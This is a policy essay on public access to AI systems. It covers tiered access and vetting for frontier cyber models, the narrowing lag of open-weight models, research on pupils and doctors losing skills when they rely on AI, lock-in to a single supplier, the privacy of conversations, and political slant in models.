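Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose permanent rules for who may use which systems. Anyone could use a system in tier 1, which is for learning, without giving a name. Tier 2 is for research, development and business, and the checks on identity and use become stricter as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 covers frontier systems and admits only vetted organizations, with a record of everything they do. An assessor would rate each system on four measures, and the highest rating would decide its tier:

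tier = max(capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety)

An agent that works alone for several days to prepare and submit claims for disability benefits might rate 2 on capability, but Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in tier 3. Claimants couldn't use it, because they aren't vetted organizations. Many programming and office agents that people can buy today would probably be in tier 3 too.

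A second weakness of the tiers is that good safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot move a system to a lower one. Fable 5 would stay in tier 3, out of reach of a freelancer who wants help with a building plan, even though its filters intervene in fewer than one session in twenty. Toh and Jain's mathematics is less restrictive than their tiers, because it lets the permitted breadth of access rise with demonstrated safety. A regulator could follow the mathematics and restrict dangerous requests instead of whole systems.

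Toh and Jain have a better answer to who should decide. They want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify each system against published criteria. Developers who rate their own models have no outside check, and legal thresholds are slow to change. Toh and Jain concede that restricting the frontier concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some model weights will leak or come from developers who ignore the rules.

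### Whether vetting favours large institutions

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too dangerous for general sale. When the government partly lifted its ban in June, it started with big American companies and agencies.

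Anthropic has since opened a more regular route. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, and should hear back in two days. Applicants need photo identification and a paid plan of any kind, so people on free accounts cannot apply.

The middle level is for organizations that test systems by attacking them with permission. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work, so a new firm with one good tester would not qualify. Anthropic reviews applications for the top level together with the US government, so a team that tests a European power grid would depend partly on American officials for access.

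Some of these requirements make sense, because a criminal can also register a company. But accreditation and paperwork are a much heavier burden for a two-person firm than for a bank. Governments could make vetting fairer by paying for small applicants' certification, letting universities or professional bodies vouch for individuals, and requiring companies to publish how many applicants of each size they accept.

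### How long a restriction can last

Open-weight models limit what vetting can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best ones trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October. Withholding a model may therefore give defenders about half a year before anyone can download something similar, although AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might take longer to match the recent jump by Mythos Preview.

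These models have few working safeguards. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). A national service can put filters around an open-weight model that it hosts, but anyone with enough chips can run a copy without them. Giving an ordinary user a filtered assistant adds very little to that risk.

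The value of the half-year depends on how many defenders can use it. Trump's order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the restricted models where appropriate. The list is sensible, but a hospital with one overworked technician may have nobody to run the models, just as few teachers in the Peruvian schools used the laptops.

Repairing shared software helps such a hospital more. Once somebody has fixed a widely used program, every organization can install the update, so the fix is a public good in the strict sense. The people it protects don't need to use AI themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to groups that help volunteers secure free software. Governments have good reason to add to that, and to help small organizations install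 updates quickly, because Epoch AI has shown that AI can work out an attack from a published fix before users receive the fix.

### Losing skills to the assistant

The June shutdown left Fable's users without it for more than two weeks. People who have let an assistant do their thinking may be worse off after losing it than if they had never had it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known evidence, an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a test without help. During practice, one group used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Another used a tutor version that withheld the answer and gave hints teachers had helped to design. The rest had only their books and notes.

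| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many pupils with the ordinary chat simply asked for the answer. GPT-4 solved only about half of the problems correctly, so some pupils may have practised mistakes. Current models make far fewer errors in school maths, but that makes copying more tempting. The pupils did not realize they had learned less.

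One reply is that people will nearly always have AI, so a test without it measures the wrong thing. If the two percentages for ordinary chat applied to the same kind of work, someone who had AI more than about a quarter of the time would produce more overall (0.26 × 148 + 0.74 × 83 ≈ 100). But a pupil who cannot do algebra will struggle with later lessons and may not notice when an assistant gets something wrong. The Argentine adults understood their task no worse after using AI, but they were doing one office task, not learning a subject.

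Trained professionals can lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using AI. The study had no randomized comparison group, and the AI was an image-recognition system, not a general assistant. Still, the drop is large enough to justify regular practice without AI in jobs where an AI failure could kill someone.

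A Stanford review from November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI in schooling, but only 52 could test cause and effect, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* in Education Week. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Even the Turkish tutor version, which avoided the harm, did not raise test scores. These findings weaken the case for giving pupils an AI allowance.

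New York City has banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles has announced a moratorium for all pupils. The evidence supports keeping answer-giving chatbots out of lessons and homework while pupils are learning a skill, but not banning every use, because the tutor version did no harm. A school ban also can't stop pupils from using free ChatGPT at home, where no teacher has set it to give hints. Schools could instead offer only a tutor version, require an attempt before each hint, and keep some tests free of AI so teachers can see what pupils know.

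When a government ties access to training, a short course like Malta's can warn people that copying answers teaches them little, but pupils who don't notice they are learning less may not act on the warning. Changing the assistant's default behavior is likely to work better. A public scheme could give pupils accounts that start in tutor mode and give adults the ordinary version, with a tutor mode for anyone studying.

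### Who controls a free assistant

A country that relies on one supplier can lose its service suddenly. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". If a country had bought every citizen a plan built around Fable, the scheme would have stopped working as intended until July. Open-weight models reduce this risk somewhat because, as AISI notes, their makers cannot change or withdraw copies already in use.

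Individuals can become locked in more gradually, as their files, past chats and preferences build up with one company. Mobile phones offer a precedent. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) found that after a 2003 rule let American customers keep their number when they changed company, prices fell by about 7 per cent on plans with the most minutes, but by only 1 per cent on plans with the fewest. A right to move chat history might likewise help heavy users of AI most. It would also strengthen a government's position when renewing a contract.

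**Privacy** is harder to protect, partly because safeguards against misuse depend on keeping records. Anthropic requires 30-day storage of all business traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability. It says it will not train models on this data and will log every time an employee looks at it. People may tell an assistant about an illness, a debt or a crime, and a court can override a company's privacy promises. In 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case made OpenAI keep users' chats, including deleted ones, for over four months. The order covered free, Plus and Pro accounts but not Enterprise customers, so the people who paid least had less privacy than large firms.

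A state-run or state-funded service could let officials read users' conversations. Someone who suspects that the benefits office can see their questions may not ask whether they have been claiming correctly. A government can reduce this fear by keeping eligibility records separate from conversations. An agency would confirm that a person qualifies and issue a credit, which the supplier would accept without learning the person's name or reporting what they asked. The law should also require a warrant before any official can see a conversation.

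### Political slant

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People found nearly all the leading models left-leaning on most of the questions, and even Democrats saw a slant. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. An answer can seem slanted and still be correct, but a public service would probably struggle to last if half the voters distrusted it.

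A slanted assistant can also change what people think. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies and divide up a city budget with a chatbot's help. People moved towards the chatbot's bias even when it went against their own party. The experiment measured opinions straight afterwards, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts, but a national assistant would talk to millions of people every day.

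State control can bias a model more than a company's own choices do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and answered less accurately. This matters for cheap public services in other countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A government that hosts one should first test it on such questions and retrain it if necessary. Democratic governments can also put pressure on AI companies. The Center for American Progress points to a Trump executive order against "woke AI" and fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release.

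Choice among suppliers protects people better than a promise of neutrality, since anyone who distrusts one assistant can ask another. That protection is weaker when all the assistants lean the same way, or when one government approves all of them. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need official approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House disputes this. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might start to prefer models that seem "government-approved". If so, a review meant to prevent hacking would leave people with fewer suppliers.

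Published contracts would let voters see what their government had agreed to, which the Maltese cannot do. A contract for a national assistant should state the price and renewal terms, how long the supplier keeps conversations, who can read them, and how people can take their data elsewhere. It should also include any instructions the government has given about political answers, and require the supplier to announce changes to them. An independent body could then check for unannounced changes by asking the assistant the same political questions every month and publishing the answers.
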